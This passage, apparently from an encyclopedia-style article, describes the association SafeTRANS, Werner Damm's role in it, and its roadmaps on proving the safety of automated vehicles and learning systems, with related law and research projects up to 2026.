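# Werner Damm, SafeTRANS and its roadmaps for safe automated transport

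## SafeTRANS, Damm's chairmanship and the first roadmaps, 2006 to 2015

SafeTRANS (Safety in Transportation Systems) is a non-profit association in Oldenburg, in north-west Germany. Its members are companies and research bodies that work on safety-critical computer systems for cars, trains, aircraft and ships. Since 2009 it has helped to produce a series of roadmaps, documents in which engineers and scientists list and rank research problems and say when industry will need the answers. Their intended readers include the ministries and European bodies that fund research. The computer scientist Werner Damm of the University of Oldenburg chaired the association for years and played a leading part in its main roadmaps. Large groups wrote these roadmaps together, so only some of the views in them can be traced to him.

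The roadmaps increasingly deal with how to show that a vehicle is safe when a computer drives it. Readers need a few terms to follow them. An embedded system is a computer built into a machine to control it, such as the unit that keeps a car's wheels from locking under braking. Cyber-physical systems are networks of embedded systems that sense and act on the physical world, such as cars that exchange their positions by radio and brake together. Before a manufacturer can put a vehicle type into service, an authority must grant type approval, also called homologation. Engineers prepare for this through verification and validation (V&V). In verification, they check that the system meets its specification, for example that the brakes respond within a required tenth of a second. In validation, they check that the system they specified is safe and fit for real use. A controller can pass verification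 but fail validation, for example because its specification doesn't account for black ice. The engineers then set out a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

Engineers are used to doing this for a braking controller. A highly automated vehicle drives itself for some time without continuous human control, and its specification has to cover the situations that other road users and the weather may create.

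### Damm and the problem of proof

Damm works on the mathematical side of this field. According to the University of Oldenburg's *Prof Dr Werner Damm*, he holds the university's chair for safety-critical embedded systems, sits on the transport board of the applied research institute OFFIS and belongs to acatech, the German academy of science and engineering. The biography also credits him with pioneering contract-based systems engineering, in which engineers write down what each component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings, so they can check whether the parts fit together before building the whole system.

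He also coordinated AVACS ("Automatic Verification and Analysis of Complex Systems"), a research centre with about 80 researchers in Oldenburg, Saarbrücken and Freiburg. The German Research Foundation funded it for twelve years, the longest term it allows. In *Intuition packed into a formal model*, a University of Oldenburg interview at the end of the project, Damm explained its aim with the example of a crossroads. Cars must coordinate to avoid collisions, and in principle their number has no limit. Whether such a system is always safe is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case. The researchers first removed information irrelevant to safety, such as registration numbers. They could then show mathematically that a proof for a certain finite number of cars is enough, and they derived that number from safety requirements such as the minimum distance between vehicles.

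Damm called results of this kind "truly revolutionary". The general problem remains undecidable, but engineers no longer have to solve it, because real traffic obeys restrictions that the general problem lacks. The method depends on knowing which details to leave out, which is easy for a registration number but would be much harder for a pedestrian's intentions. Damm credited the success to a team that understood both the applications and the proof procedures. He also warned that companies often start building something for pragmatic reasons and end up with a system that nobody can analyse. He said this may be tolerable in logistics but is "simply unacceptable" in autonomous cars.

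### How the association works

Eight organisations founded SafeTRANS in Berlin on 8 December 2006, according to an anniversary notice from SafeTRANS (2023). They were the companies Airbus, Bosch, Continental Teves, Daimler and Siemens, and the research institutions University of Oldenburg, OFFIS and German Aerospace Center (DLR). In a university press release on the news service idw, Damm traced the founding to closer cooperation among research partners.

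The statutes have the same date. MKM Menke & Kollegen's audit report, *Prüfungsbericht zum 31. Dezember 2020*, summarises them. The association exists to promote research on transport safety by drawing up a strategic research agenda, initiating projects, maintaining development platforms and publishing results. Its members and office holders are organisations. The University of Oldenburg holds the chair, and Siemens and DLR are deputies. A steering board elects these three for two-year terms. Industry must have at least as many seats on that board as research. In 2020 there were five research bodies and four companies, so the Fraunhofer group of computing institutes gave up its seat. The same arrangement held in 2024. SafeTRANS's *About us* now lists five research bodies and only two companies, so three of the research bodies would have to give up their seats under that rule.

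Membership fell from 29 at the end of 2022 to 25 on 1 January 2026. Two founders, Daimler and Continental, were already missing from the 2020 list.

SafeTRANS has a modest budget. Treuhand Weser-Ems, which audited the 2024 accounts, reported income of 155,131 euros. Member fees supplied 82,000 euros, grants and project work 68,281, and conferences the rest. Staff cost about 90,000 euros, and the year ended with a loss of 5,265 euros. Project income varies from year to year. In 2020 it was 118,600 euros out of a total of 197,250.

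SafeTRANS is too small to fund research programmes, so it tries to influence those who can. Its members meet in round tables and working groups to agree on priorities that several industries share. They write these into a roadmap and present it to ministries and European bodies. When a suitable funding programme opens, SafeTRANS helps members find partners, settle on a topic and prepare the application. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) similarly describes its work as placing priority topics in national and European funding programmes. SafeTRANS lists no specific legislative proposals there and reports spending no more than 10,000 euros on lobbying in 2025.

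In his book chapter *SafeTRANS* (2017), Jürgen Niehaus, the association's managing director, lists a number of European and German projects on development tools for critical systems, among them CESAR, with an effort of 60 million euros. He says that members of SafeTRANS incubated most of these projects, but large firms such as Airbus and Siemens might well have formed the consortia without an association. Klaus Grimm of Daimler, writing as a founding member in the first SafeTRANS newsletter (2009), did say that his side would continue to use the association for this purpose.

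On its page *Strategic R&D Alignment*, SafeTRANS offers members the "inclusion of own topics in funding programs", so the organisations that name the research priorities are also likely to apply for the money. A roadmap is therefore both a technical judgement and a bid for funds. The priorities may still be right, since the people who build braking systems know best where their methods fail.

### The dates of the chairmanship

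The start and end dates of Damm's chairmanship are uncertain. The university holds the chair, so the audit reports name the organisation and list the person only as its representative. Damm was chairman by late 2014, when he signed an editorial as chairman in the newsletter of SafeTRANS (2014). He signed the 2020 accounts for the university in September 2021, and the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023) still lists him as chair on 7 June 2023. The entry of 3 June 2026 lists Martin Fränzle, a colleague of Damm's at Oldenburg who developed verification algorithms for Airbus. The handover therefore took place between those two dates, and the university kept the chair. Damm's university biography, last changed in June 2026, is out of date and still lists him as chairman.

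### The National Roadmap Embedded Systems, 2009

SafeTRANS's first large roadmap came out on 8 December 2009, three years to the day after the association was founded, to coincide with the federal government's fourth IT summit. The electrical industry association ZVEI published the roadmap, and SafeTRANS (2009) reported in its newsletter that it was moderating and coordinating the work. Damm led the seven-member steering group, whose other members came from Siemens, Daimler, the aerospace company EADS, the Technical University of Munich and Fraunhofer.

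ZVEI's *Nationale Roadmap Embedded Systems* (2009) was meant to add detail to two existing government strategies, the High-Tech Strategy and the research strategy IKT2020. The steering group argued that much of German industry depends on embedded systems, even though customers do not see them. It put the German market at 18.7 billion euros in 2007, the third largest after the United States and Japan. It also estimated that electrical and electronic components made up about a quarter of a car's value and would reach 35% by 2015.

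From there the group worked backwards. It described social needs through scenarios, such as independent living in old age or driving without accidents, asked what technical abilities each would require, and arranged the necessary research on a timeline. Six priorities came out of this:

- interaction between technical systems that do not share a common language;
- autonomous systems that keep working in surroundings nobody can predict well;
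- a shared picture of a situation, in real time, so that several vehicles or machines can coordinate their manoeuvres;
- safe and secure systems;
- common architectures across industries;
- virtual engineering, meaning better development methods with which engineers can check a concept early.

The group estimated that the necessary research would cost well over 2.5 billion euros over ten years. It also called for open standards across industries, shared technology platforms and new training programmes.

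The group distinguished safety from security, a distinction German often blurs because *Sicherheit* can mean either. A system is safe if it poses no danger, and secure if it withstands misuse and attack from outside. The group considered existing IT security concepts useful but insufficient, because they often neglect safety and the ways in which poor security can make a machine dangerous. In the introductory chapters, evidence of safety appears mainly as a condition for bringing products to market, alongside privacy and studies of public acceptance. The priorities were not yet arranged around proving self-driving cars safe, and the examples of autonomy come from the seabed, disaster zones and outer space.

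Niehaus calls the roadmap one of the major reference documents of the federal research ministry's programme for embedded and cyber-physical systems. He adds that its contents were taken up in ARTEMIS, a European public-private partnership for research on embedded systems, and in its successor ECSEL. As managing director of SafeTRANS, he is hardly a neutral source, and ARTEMIS was already running before the roadmap appeared. In a newsletter that SafeTRANS (2009) published ahead of the summit, Rainer Jansen of the research ministry listed ARTEMIS and SPES 2020, a German research alliance on embedded software, as funding already under way. The steering group itself recommended ARTEMIS as an existing instrument. The roadmap may have shaped later calls for proposals, but it cannot have brought these programmes about.

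The roadmap's influence is also hard to separate from that of the people who wrote it. Members of the steering group represented SPES 2020 and another German research alliance, or had leading roles in ARTEMIS. If a topic from the roadmap later appeared in a European call, these members could have proposed it themselves.

People outside SafeTRANS certainly read the roadmap. Broy reprinted it under the names of Damm and his colleagues in *Cyber-Physical Systems*, an acatech volume with a greeting by Georg Schütte. The digital industry association BITKOM based the outlook chapter of its guide to embedded systems on the roadmap. A call for proposals that cited it, or recognisably adopted one of its six priorities, would be much better evidence of influence on funding than a reprint.

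### From agendaCPS to the automotive roadmap

The next document came from acatech rather than SafeTRANS. In 2012 Eva Geisberger and Manfred Broy edited *agendaCPS*, a research agenda that moved the discussion from single embedded systems to networked, cyber-physical ones. According to SafeTRANS's summary, the agenda's goals were for Germany to master the technology and its economic use while paying attention to whether society accepts it. Broy had also sat on the 2009 steering group.

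Niehaus describes SafeTRANS's contribution to the agenda as significant and the agenda as a major input to Industrie 4.0, the research ministry's initiative for networked manufacturing. OFFIS's *Werner Damm* likewise credits Damm with contributions to *agendaCPS* and the Industrie 4.0 roadmap. Both accounts come from institutions that Damm helped to run. Niehaus does not identify an idea that passed from SafeTRANS through the agenda into the initiative, so SafeTRANS's influence on Industrie 4.0 is plausible but only very loosely established.

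SafeTRANS returned to its own field with the automotive roadmap. According to its press release, Klaus Grimm, then still at Daimler, had started the initiative in a specialist group of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German computing society. SafeTRANS and the car industry association VDA joined, and a steering group of about twenty experts from carmakers, suppliers and universities led the work. OFFIS says that Damm chaired the group, but the roadmap lists him only as a member. GI, VDA and SafeTRANS's *Eingebettete Systeme in der Automobilindustrie* (2015) is dated 21 September 2015, and the partners presented it at the IAA motor show.

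The method resembled that of 2009, with a time horizon of 2030 and a focus on one industry. The experts collected trends in society and technology and turned them into four scenarios: people at the centre of mobility, zero accidents, clean and efficient transport, and maintenance after sale. From these they derived the functions future cars would need, the skills developers would need and the technologies required for both. Experts from industry and research then reviewed the results several times.

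The group mainly demanded coordination. Cars were beginning to exchange data with each other and with their surroundings, so the group argued that competitors had to act together on standards and on pre-competitive research, which rivals can share before it turns into products. Money plays a smaller part in the argument than in 2009, but the summary opens with a quotation from the government's own strategy, which already listed "intelligent mobility" as one of six priority tasks. The experts were again following public policy while trying to steer it. Niehaus does not claim that this roadmap affected funding. He could hardly have seen an effect yet, because he was still checking his chapter's references a week after the roadmap's date.

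Automated driving had meanwhile moved to the front of the technical part, where the experts divided the task into recognising the surroundings, judging the situation, choosing and carrying out a strategy, and designing and qualifying the system as a whole. A separate chapter deals with models of the driver, for a reason that Damm's 2014 editorial makes clearer. In it he asked how anyone could prove that a human is able to take over the driving when necessary. In the AVACS interview he gave the example of a passenger who is watching a film when a tyre goes flat, the lorry in front loses its load, and the car hands back control, a situation that a proof about the car alone does not cover. Damm wrote that SafeTRANS would help answer such questions, and in 2015 it set up a working group on highly automated systems.

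## The 2016 roadmap on testing and approving highly automated systems

The working group on highly automated systems wrote the first SafeTRANS roadmap mainly about proving safety. The SafeTRANS newsletter *Paradigmenwechsel Hochautomatisierung* (2016) dates the group's start to November 2014 rather than 2015. The 44 participants, from the car, aviation, rail and maritime sectors, looked for shared problems in a series of workshops. They came from companies such as Airbus, BMW, Bosch, Daimler and Siemens and from research bodies such as DLR and Fraunhofer. Peter Heidl of Bosch and Werner Damm edited the results.

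The group started from an economic premise. In *Recommendations on Actions and Research Challenges*, the English management summary, Heidl and Damm warn that European transport industries could lose their lead, and that no single organisation can afford the necessary research, validation and infrastructure. The summary gives no cost estimate, and an association that brings companies together for joint projects has an obvious interest in the claim that none can afford the work alone. That claim now looks too strong for building the vehicles. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, private fleets in China and the United States had reached 8,000 driverless taxis by 2025. The claim is more convincing for shared standards and test catalogues, which a company can't establish for its competitors.

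### Four stages of automation

The group sorted automated systems by the kind of situation they can handle:

- Functional systems carry out a limited task in an exactly specified setting, such as parking a car or landing an aircraft. People plan the task in advance.
- Mission-oriented systems make their own way through a chain of situations, each of which engineers have specified beforehand. A motorway pilot is an example. It plans its route and manoeuvres while driving.
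- Collaborative systems negotiate their goals and plans with other machines or with people. One car might agree to slow down so that another can merge.
- Autopoietic systems learn without supervision while they are in operation, and pass on what they have learned to other systems. Damm and Kalmar, in *Autonome Systeme*, an article from 2017, mention underwater vehicles that explore the seabed beneath the Arctic, where they may meet objects that nobody has described to them.

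The word "autopoietic", roughly "self-producing", comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. In *Forschungsherausforderungen und Handlungsempfehlungen*, the German version of the paper, Heidl and Damm expect the stages to develop in parallel, each about a decade behind the one before.

The group considered most systems of 2016 functional and thought industry was close to mission-oriented ones. A few simple forms of collaboration already existed, but systems could not learn in operation and would not be able to in the near future. Outside the car industry, the group pointed to remotely piloted aircraft that keep flying on their own for a limited time if they lose their data link, autonomous underwater vehicles, and driverless metros.

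The metros run without drivers but are still at an early stage of the scheme. Damm and Kalmar explain that they are comparatively easy to automate because the trains are much alike, they need no steering, and barriers close off many of the lines. A driverless city taxi fits the scheme less well because it looks like a mission-oriented system, but nobody can specify in advance every situation it will meet.

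### Why test driving is not enough

Heidl and Damm write that before an authority approves a new system, engineers must know which situations the system must recognise and how precisely, what evidence of safety they must supply, and which methods and regulations they need. Test drives cannot answer these questions, because the system's surroundings are too complex for any feasible number of them to cover.

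The group's summary puts no number on this. The following calculation is an independent illustration, not the group's own. Suppose that fatal accidents occur independently of each other at a constant rate of r per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is then e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, testers need a distance so long that a car with rate r would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it without a fatal accident:

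e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

Germany has recently had just under 3,000 road deaths and just over 700 billion vehicle-kilometres a year. If each death counts as one fatal accident, r is about 4 per billion kilometres, and the test has to cover about 750 million kilometres. A hundred test cars that each drive 100,000 kilometres a year would need 75 years. If one fatal accident happens during the test, the required distance rises to about 4.7/r, or 1.2 billion kilometres. A major software change could make the kilometres already driven irrelevant.

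Motorways have fewer deaths per kilometre than other roads, so a system built for motorways needs an even longer test. Helmut Schittenhelm, who managed testing at Mercedes-Benz for the research project PEGASUS, likewise spoke of "billions of test kilometres" in *Daimler tests automated driving as a part of the PEGASUS project* (TaaS News).

The calculation looks less hopeless once vehicles are in service. If 8,000 driverless taxis each covered 100,000 kilometres a year, they would drive 800 million kilometres a year in total. But the taxis belong to different companies and run different software in different cities, so their combined distance cannot be counted as a test of one system. They also reach that distance only after authorities have allowed them onto the road.

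The group is concerned more with the variety of situations a car is tested in than with the distance it drives. A car can drive a billion kilometres in dry weather without showing how it copes with snow, so its engineers have to know which situations matter, however much driving they can afford.

### From context models to a trust centre

The group therefore wanted manufacturers to do most of the proof in simulation before launch and correct it with data from vehicles in service. The process begins with a context model, a formal description of the surroundings where the vehicle must work. It covers the types of object on the road, their physical properties and likely behaviour, and how accurately and confidently the vehicle must know each of these. The research list in the management summary also includes statistics on how often people break traffic rules, because a simulation in which all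 drivers obeyed them would be too easy. Heidl and Damm called for an open, industry-led European standard for such models.

Engineers derive a catalogue of scenarios from the context model. A scenario might describe a car joining a motorway from a slip road, with the speeds, the gap between vehicles and the weather as adjustable values. The scenario also specifies how an automated vehicle should respond, so that an authority can use it for type approval.

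The manufacturer would then run a model of the vehicle, including its sensors, through these scenarios. Accredited bodies would oversee the virtual tests in a publicly accessible test environment, and further specifications would define what remains to be checked on the road. The group wanted a formal chain of argument combining the evidence from virtual and road tests into one safety case that authorities would accept.

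Once the vehicles are in service, their manufacturers send field data to a trust centre, an independent and publicly accredited body, under a voluntary commitment by the industry. SafeTRANS specified that the data should identify neither people nor manufacturers. Experts at the centre analyse the data and recommend new functions, abilities and test scenarios.

In a hypothetical case, cars of several makes brake late at dusk for cyclists towing trailers. The trust centre finds the pattern and adds the situation to the catalogue. Every manufacturer must then pass the new test, even if its cars have not yet encountered such a cyclist. The manufacturers improve their software, test it virtually and install it in the fleet. Heidl and Damm call this a "meta-level learning process". People examine the experience of the whole fleet and decide what to change, so the individual car does not learn by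 itself.

This is a sensible way to deal with rare situations, but it has weaknesses. A car that fails to detect a cyclist may not record that anything went wrong, so the most dangerous perception errors could be missing from the data unless the car also stores raw sensor recordings. Removing the manufacturer's identity protects companies from embarrassment but can also remove the sensor details that analysts need to explain an error.

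The group acknowledged that the virtual tests also depend on solving open research problems. One problem on its list is how engineers can guarantee that testing short sequences of scenarios is enough to cover all possible sequences. A car may handle heavy rain, a lane closure and a sudden braking manoeuvre separately but fail when they follow one another.

### Splitting the safety proof

The group proposed dividing the proof in two to make it manageable. Engineers would first show that the vehicle behaves safely if it observes the surrounding traffic perfectly and completely. They would then show that it observes all relevant objects with enough precision and confidence, along the whole chain from the sensors to the combined picture, including information it receives by radio.

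The group did not write this as a formula, but elementary probability gives one:

P(accident) ≤ P(accident | perception adequate) + P(perception inadequate).

The first term on the right is the probability of an accident when the vehicle's picture of its surroundings is good enough. The second is the probability that the picture is not good enough. The sum is an upper limit because it counts every failure of perception as an accident.

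In an invented example, the chance of an accident with adequate perception in an hour of driving is 1 in 10 million, and the chance of inadequate perception is 1 in 1 million. The limit is then 1.1 in a million, and perception accounts for ten elevenths of it. Making the driving strategy ten times safer would lower the limit only to 1.01 in a million. If only one perception failure in a hundred leads to an accident, the true risk is far below the limit, but engineers need further evidence to claim that.

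The split lets specialists check driving decisions with mathematical proofs or in simulation, and separately check sensors with measurements in rain, fog and darkness. This approach resembles the contract-based engineering for which Damm became known.

The two halves fit together only if "adequate" means the same in both, but the group assumes perfect observation in the first and promises only sufficient precision in the second. A manoeuvre that is safe when the car knows the exact distance to a lorry may be unsafe when the estimate is half a metre out. To close this gap, engineers must prove the driving strategy safe for every error within the range they call adequate. The group's research list includes the related task of determining how accurately the vehicle must know each object, given the manoeuvre it is planning. SafeTRANS returned to perception errors in 2024.

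### What the group ranked first

Heidl and Damm rate each research topic by its importance and by when industry will need results. These six show the range:

| Research topic | Priority | Results needed |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models of the vehicle's surroundings | High | Within 5 years |
| Safe handover between person and system | High | Within 5 years |
| Splitting the proof into behaviour and perception | High | Within 5 years |
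| Coping with an open environment | High | Within 10 years |
| Checking components that learn | Medium | Within 10 years |
| Guaranteeing the safety of systems that learn in operation | Low | In more than 10 years |

The ratings would have given a ministry only limited help in choosing what to fund, because 34 of the 51 topics are rated simply "high", and 26 of those are needed within five years. So many topics have this rating that each participating company could find its own concerns among them.

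The group gave learning in operation a low rating because it thought such systems were far off. Damm and Kalmar also attribute the rating to the safety standards of the time, under which engineers could hardly show that a system was still safe after it had changed itself. Engineers therefore left neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) unchanged after training. Even then, according to Damm and Kalmar, a network remains hard to predict because it is so complex and has so many possible inputs.

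The list should have given this problem more attention. Its entry on learning components is about how to certify changes that a system makes to itself while running. There is no separate entry for networks that engineers train before deployment and then freeze, although such networks were already becoming good at recognising images. The topics on sensors and perception address part of the problem, but even a perfect model of a camera does not explain why a network mistakes one object for another.

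### The rules in 2026

Several of the group's recommendations now have counterparts in law. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their virtual test tools are credible, equip vehicles to store safety-relevant data, and monitor and report on vehicles in service. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but an official of the responsible working party told AFP that they would take effect in January 2027, according to the CTV News report.

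The regulators also accepted that road tests alone are insufficient. According to the official summary published in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must combine virtual, track and road tests in a documented safety case. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that, at a meeting in March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts relied more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark. The 2016 working group had wanted both approaches, with an accepted set of scenarios at the centre of approval.

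The rules differ most from the roadmap on field data. The working group proposed that companies volunteer anonymous data to an independent centre, which would turn the data into tests for everyone. Under the UN rules, each manufacturer must monitor its own vehicles and report on them. EU type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles have also required in-service reports since 2022. Compulsory reporting makes it harder for a company to conceal failures, but it does not by itself give competitors a common test suite.

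German law comes a little closer to the trust centre the group had in mind. The country's law on driverless vehicles took effect in July 2021, and the federal states approved the accompanying ordinance in May 2022, according to a Bundestag paper. Under the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of such a vehicle must store data such as its position, the weather and any faults, and give them to the Federal Motor Transport Authority on request. The authority may pass data that do not identify individuals to researchers. But the authority is a regulator, whereas the group wanted a body that companies would trust because it could not tell whose cars had failed.

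In the roadmap, Heidl and Damm mention voice, video and data recorders as a possible way to decide who is liable after an accident, which requires data that identify the vehicle. They asked for a legal framework but did not say who should pay. Damm and Kalmar also wrote that lawmakers would have to reconsider liability, and they cited the European Parliament's demand for a "black box" that records the logic behind a robot's decisions. The recording duties in German and UN law are narrower, since they cover positions and faults but the records do not have to show why a car chose a manoeuvre.

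German law still holds the keeper of a vehicle liable for accidents regardless of fault, even when no one is driving, so an injured person can claim compensation without first proving a software error. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software counts as a product, and applies to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026.

These similarities are not evidence that the roadmap shaped the law. Aviation had long used recorders and incident reports, and regulators facing the same testing problem could have reached similar answers on their own.

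### PEGASUS and the order of events

The publicly funded project closest to the roadmap is PEGASUS, in which German companies and researchers developed criteria, tools and scenarios for approving highly automated driving. It ran from 1 January 2016 to 30 June 2019, according to Form's *PEGASUS Method for Assessment of Highly Automated Driving Function*. It had 17 partners and a budget of about 34.5 million euros, including 16.3 million in public subsidies. DLR's *PEGASUS* names the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy as the contracting authority. The project was narrower than the roadmap. According to the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), its example was a motorway system whose driver need not watch the road but must take over when asked.

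The published roadmap cannot have led the ministry to fund PEGASUS, which began before the roadmap came out. Heidl and Damm announced the full text for September 2016 in the English summary and for November in the German one. The newsletter reported that it was published that autumn, but SafeTRANS's *Strategische F&E-Ausrichtung (Roadmapping)* lists it under 2017.

The working group had started 14 months before the project, so its discussions could have influenced the application. BMW, Bosch, Continental, Daimler and DLR took part in both, and Damm's institute OFFIS was a subcontractor in PEGASUS. *Testing of Highly Automated Driving Functions* (Mazzega, Köster and Lemmer, 2016) cites a PEGASUS paper that Köster and Lemmer had co-written, and both also contributed to the roadmap. With so many people in common, ideas could just as easily have passed from the preparations for PEGASUS into the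 roadmap.

Two successor projects, VVM (on methods of verification and validation) and SET Level (on simulation), began in 2019. The roadmap came early enough that it could have influenced them, but PEGASUS is the simpler explanation. SafeTRANS and its partners themselves called PEGASUS the "root project" for a series of follow-up projects on scenario-based testing in their announcement of a 2018 workshop, reproduced on SafeTRANS's *Roadmapping* page.

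The case that the roadmap had influence is stronger at European level. ECSEL, the European funding partnership, based its calls for proposals on an agenda that three industry associations drew up. According to SafeTRANS, its members and office played a major part in revising this agenda for 2017, especially on mobility, design methods and cyber-physical systems. SafeTRANS expected the topics in the 2017 call to include a common model of the environment for "system context modelling as well as test scenarios", which is almost exactly what the roadmap put first. Heinrich Daembkes of Airbus, who contributed to the roadmap, was president of ARTEMIS-IA, one of the three associations, until October 2016.

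SafeTRANS gives this account without identifying who proposed the topic. The account does show a specific way the group's priorities could reach a funder, in which the published roadmap may have mattered less than its authors' seats on the committees that drafted the agenda.

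## People, learning systems and certification in the papers of 2018 to 2021

On 30 and 31 October 2018, about 50 people from research organisations and public authorities met in Washington, D.C., to compare how Germany and the United States were preparing to test and approve automated cars. According to SafeTRANS, a US-German project on large cyber-physical systems organised the workshop, with money from the US National Science Foundation and the German Research Foundation. DLR hosted it and SafeTRANS helped organise it. The organisers wanted to find gaps in research on safety, testing and law that the two countries could close together.

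Damm presented the results in *Societal and Technological Research Challenges for Highly Automated Road Transportation Systems*. Industry could in principle build highly automated vehicles, but it lacked the methods and standards to show that they were safe. The 2016 working group had largely agreed, but the open questions in Washington included whether testing could establish an acceptable level of risk within a reasonable budget and development time.

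Perception was the first of the two main challenges on Damm's slides. A safe car must miss virtually no real hazards, but it is only useful if it also raises very few false alarms. These aims conflict because a car sensitive enough never to miss a child will also brake more often for a plastic bag. The second challenge was simulation, for which engineers lacked accurate models of sensors and their failures, the weather, and human drivers who meet an automated car.

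Damm names few concrete differences between Germany and the United States, but he reports that approaches to safety and the risks people accept vary from country to country. The workshop therefore recommended global standards for methods and definitions, with each country setting its own pass marks. The methods also had to suit certification by either the manufacturer or a third party, since American carmakers certify their own cars to federal standards, whereas German ones need type approval.

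The workshop also called for an open database of real traffic situations and a common scenario catalogue, both run by an independent organisation. This resembles the trust centre of 2016, but the 2016 group wanted to hide which manufacturer the data came from. The Washington recommendations include public reports on crashes and on disengagements, when the automation stops driving. Under the recommendations, companies would also share data in a way that protects their intellectual property, which will be difficult whenever a crash report has to explain which sensor failed.

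### Five scales for people and machines

In the same year SafeTRANS started a working group on resilient, learning and evolutionary systems, again under Damm and Heidl. It published their draft, *Safety, Security, and Certifiability of Future Man-Machine Systems*, in 2019 and their second version, *SafeTRANS Roadmap on Safety, Security, and Certifiability of Future Man-Machine Systems*, in January 2021. Each version consists of a roadmap and a shorter position paper. A library record lists the second version at 64 pages, which is probably the length of the position paper, since the draft roadmap already had nearly 130.

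The group looked for a way to judge the complexity of systems in which people and machines act together. SafeTRANS (2020) reported in its newsletter that the experts analysed many real systems and identified five dimensions of complexity, most of them with several scales. A system here can be one machine, a group of machines, or a mixed collective of machines and people. The group measured complexity relative to the system, because a task that is easy for one system may be hard for another. Fog, for example, is a greater problem for a car with only cameras than for one that also has radar.

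| Dimension | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Fully determined surroundings | Unknown surroundings |
| Strength | Single manoeuvres, supervised learning, changes controlled from outside | Autopoietic autonomy, inspiration, self-evolution |
| Responsibility and reflection | Responsibility for a manoeuvre | Autopoietic responsibility |
| Integrity and certification | Correct information, certification before use | Sound learning, certified compliance with ethical principles |
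| Cooperation | Shared awareness of a situation | Collective learning and "collective consciousness" |

The scale for autonomy keeps the four stages of 2016 almost unchanged, but autonomy is now only one part of "strength". This is an improvement because engineers can rate a machine's learning separately from its autonomy. In 2016 learning in operation belonged to the most advanced stage, so a simple machine that learns did not fit any stage. The upper ends of the new scales are less useful, because it is hard to imagine how an inspector would test a system for inspiration or collective consciousness.

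In the dimension of integrity and certification, engineers must first prove the integrity of information, then that of the system's state, its plans, its evolution and finally its learning. Certification starts off-line, before the system enters service, and then moves on-line, while the system runs. In the later steps, the system's actions must also be justified, first against rules and then against ethical principles.

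### A train on the scales

Line 1 of the Paris metro, which SafeTRANS later used as an example, is at the lower end. The trains run fully automatically, and the construction of the track and stations keeps people and other trains out of their way. The context is therefore largely determined, so engineers can complete most of the proof before the line opens.

The following steps extend the example and do not come from the roadmap. A regional train on an open line may meet a fallen tree or a person at a level crossing, so its context is only partly known. It needs a learned obstacle detector, and its engineers must show that the detector's information is correct. If the train also negotiates with other trains about which goes first at a junction, the engineers must also show that its plans are sound and fit the other trains' plans.

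Certification changes most when the operator retrains the detector with data from the whole fleet, because the train in service then differs from the one inspectors approved. Either inspectors approve each update before installation, or monitors on the train check the update in service. A signaller who sees the train stop on an empty line will also want to know why. At the top of the scale, the operator would have to justify an emergency stop that injures standing passengers to avoid hitting someone on the track.

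The group estimated whether engineers would master each step by 2027, between 2027 and 2035, or later. It gave some steps a fourth label, "by 2027 with restrictions that reduce complexity". The Paris metro fits this label well, because its operator kept obstacles off the line instead of solving the problem of recognising every possible one. SafeTRANS concedes that guaranteeing a clear route is expensive and has limited uses, and a city could hardly fence off all its streets.

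### What changed after 2016

Learning in operation, previously last on the priority list, became central to the classification. The group had not found a way to prove such learning safe, but it now had separate names for what had to be proved, such as whether a system's learning is sound and whether its evolution stays within bounds.

The role of people changed less sharply. In the 2016 summary, SafeTRANS expected automation to increase safety by "overcoming the uncertainty of humans", but it also wanted people and machines to collaborate on the level of intentions. In the later roadmap, people can be part of the system being assessed. An operator's misunderstanding of a machine then counts as a system failure, so engineers can no longer simply blame the operator.

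Götz Anspach von Broecker of Airbus, which contributed to the roadmap, explained the interest in resilience in an interview with the newsletter. Aircraft engineers traditionally rely on redundancy, so that a second system takes over when the first fails. He said this isn't always possible, and that the whole system should then be able to continue with somewhat lower performance.

He called integrity and certification the most urgent of the five dimensions. But he said that the technical means of making networked systems safe already existed, and that the legal and social foundations were missing. This contradicts the Washington finding that the methods were insufficient. His view is easier to defend for aircraft, which fly under air traffic control, than for cars among cyclists and children. The later work on neural networks also supports the Washington finding.

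The group made ten recommendations to managers and politicians, aiming to make safety a mark of quality "Made in Germany". SafeTRANS said that the roadmap would contribute to the 2021 edition of the research agenda behind the ECSEL calls. Niehaus shared responsibility for the agenda's chapter on architectures and design methods, so SafeTRANS again had a say in the topics. But SafeTRANS made its statement about the roadmap before the agenda was finished, so the statement does not show which topics the roadmap added.

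### Research in Oldenburg

Much of the research behind this turn took place near the association's office. Damm was the spokesperson of a research centre on safety-critical socio-technical systems, in which people and machines run a process together. Lower Saxony gave the centre five million euros. In the summer of 2020 the University of Oldenburg brought its projects on such systems together in a centre for "human-cyber-physical systems". Damm became its director, with the psychologist Christoph Herrmann as his deputy. Niehaus became its managing director and kept the same post at SafeTRANS.

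A larger investment went to DLR's new Institute of Systems Engineering for Future Mobility, also in Oldenburg, which grew out of the transport division of OFFIS. The federal and state governments planned to spend eight million euros a year on it, and the state added 20 million for the set-up. The roadmap is very unlikely to have prompted this decision, because the federal government approved the institute in 2019 and its draft came out only at the end of that year.

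The institute did use the roadmap afterwards. In his slides, *New systems engineering approach for autonomous systems*, Bolles (2022) quoted several of its research questions, including what machines can be responsible for and how a technical system could represent dignity. He then went through the usual tools of systems engineering, such as scenario generation and simulation, and asked whether they covered these questions. He proposed a discipline called "autonomics" that would also draw on psychology, sociology and law. The slides show that people read the roadmap, though Bolles worked at an institute that came out of Damm's own.

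### The proposal on safe and explainable AI

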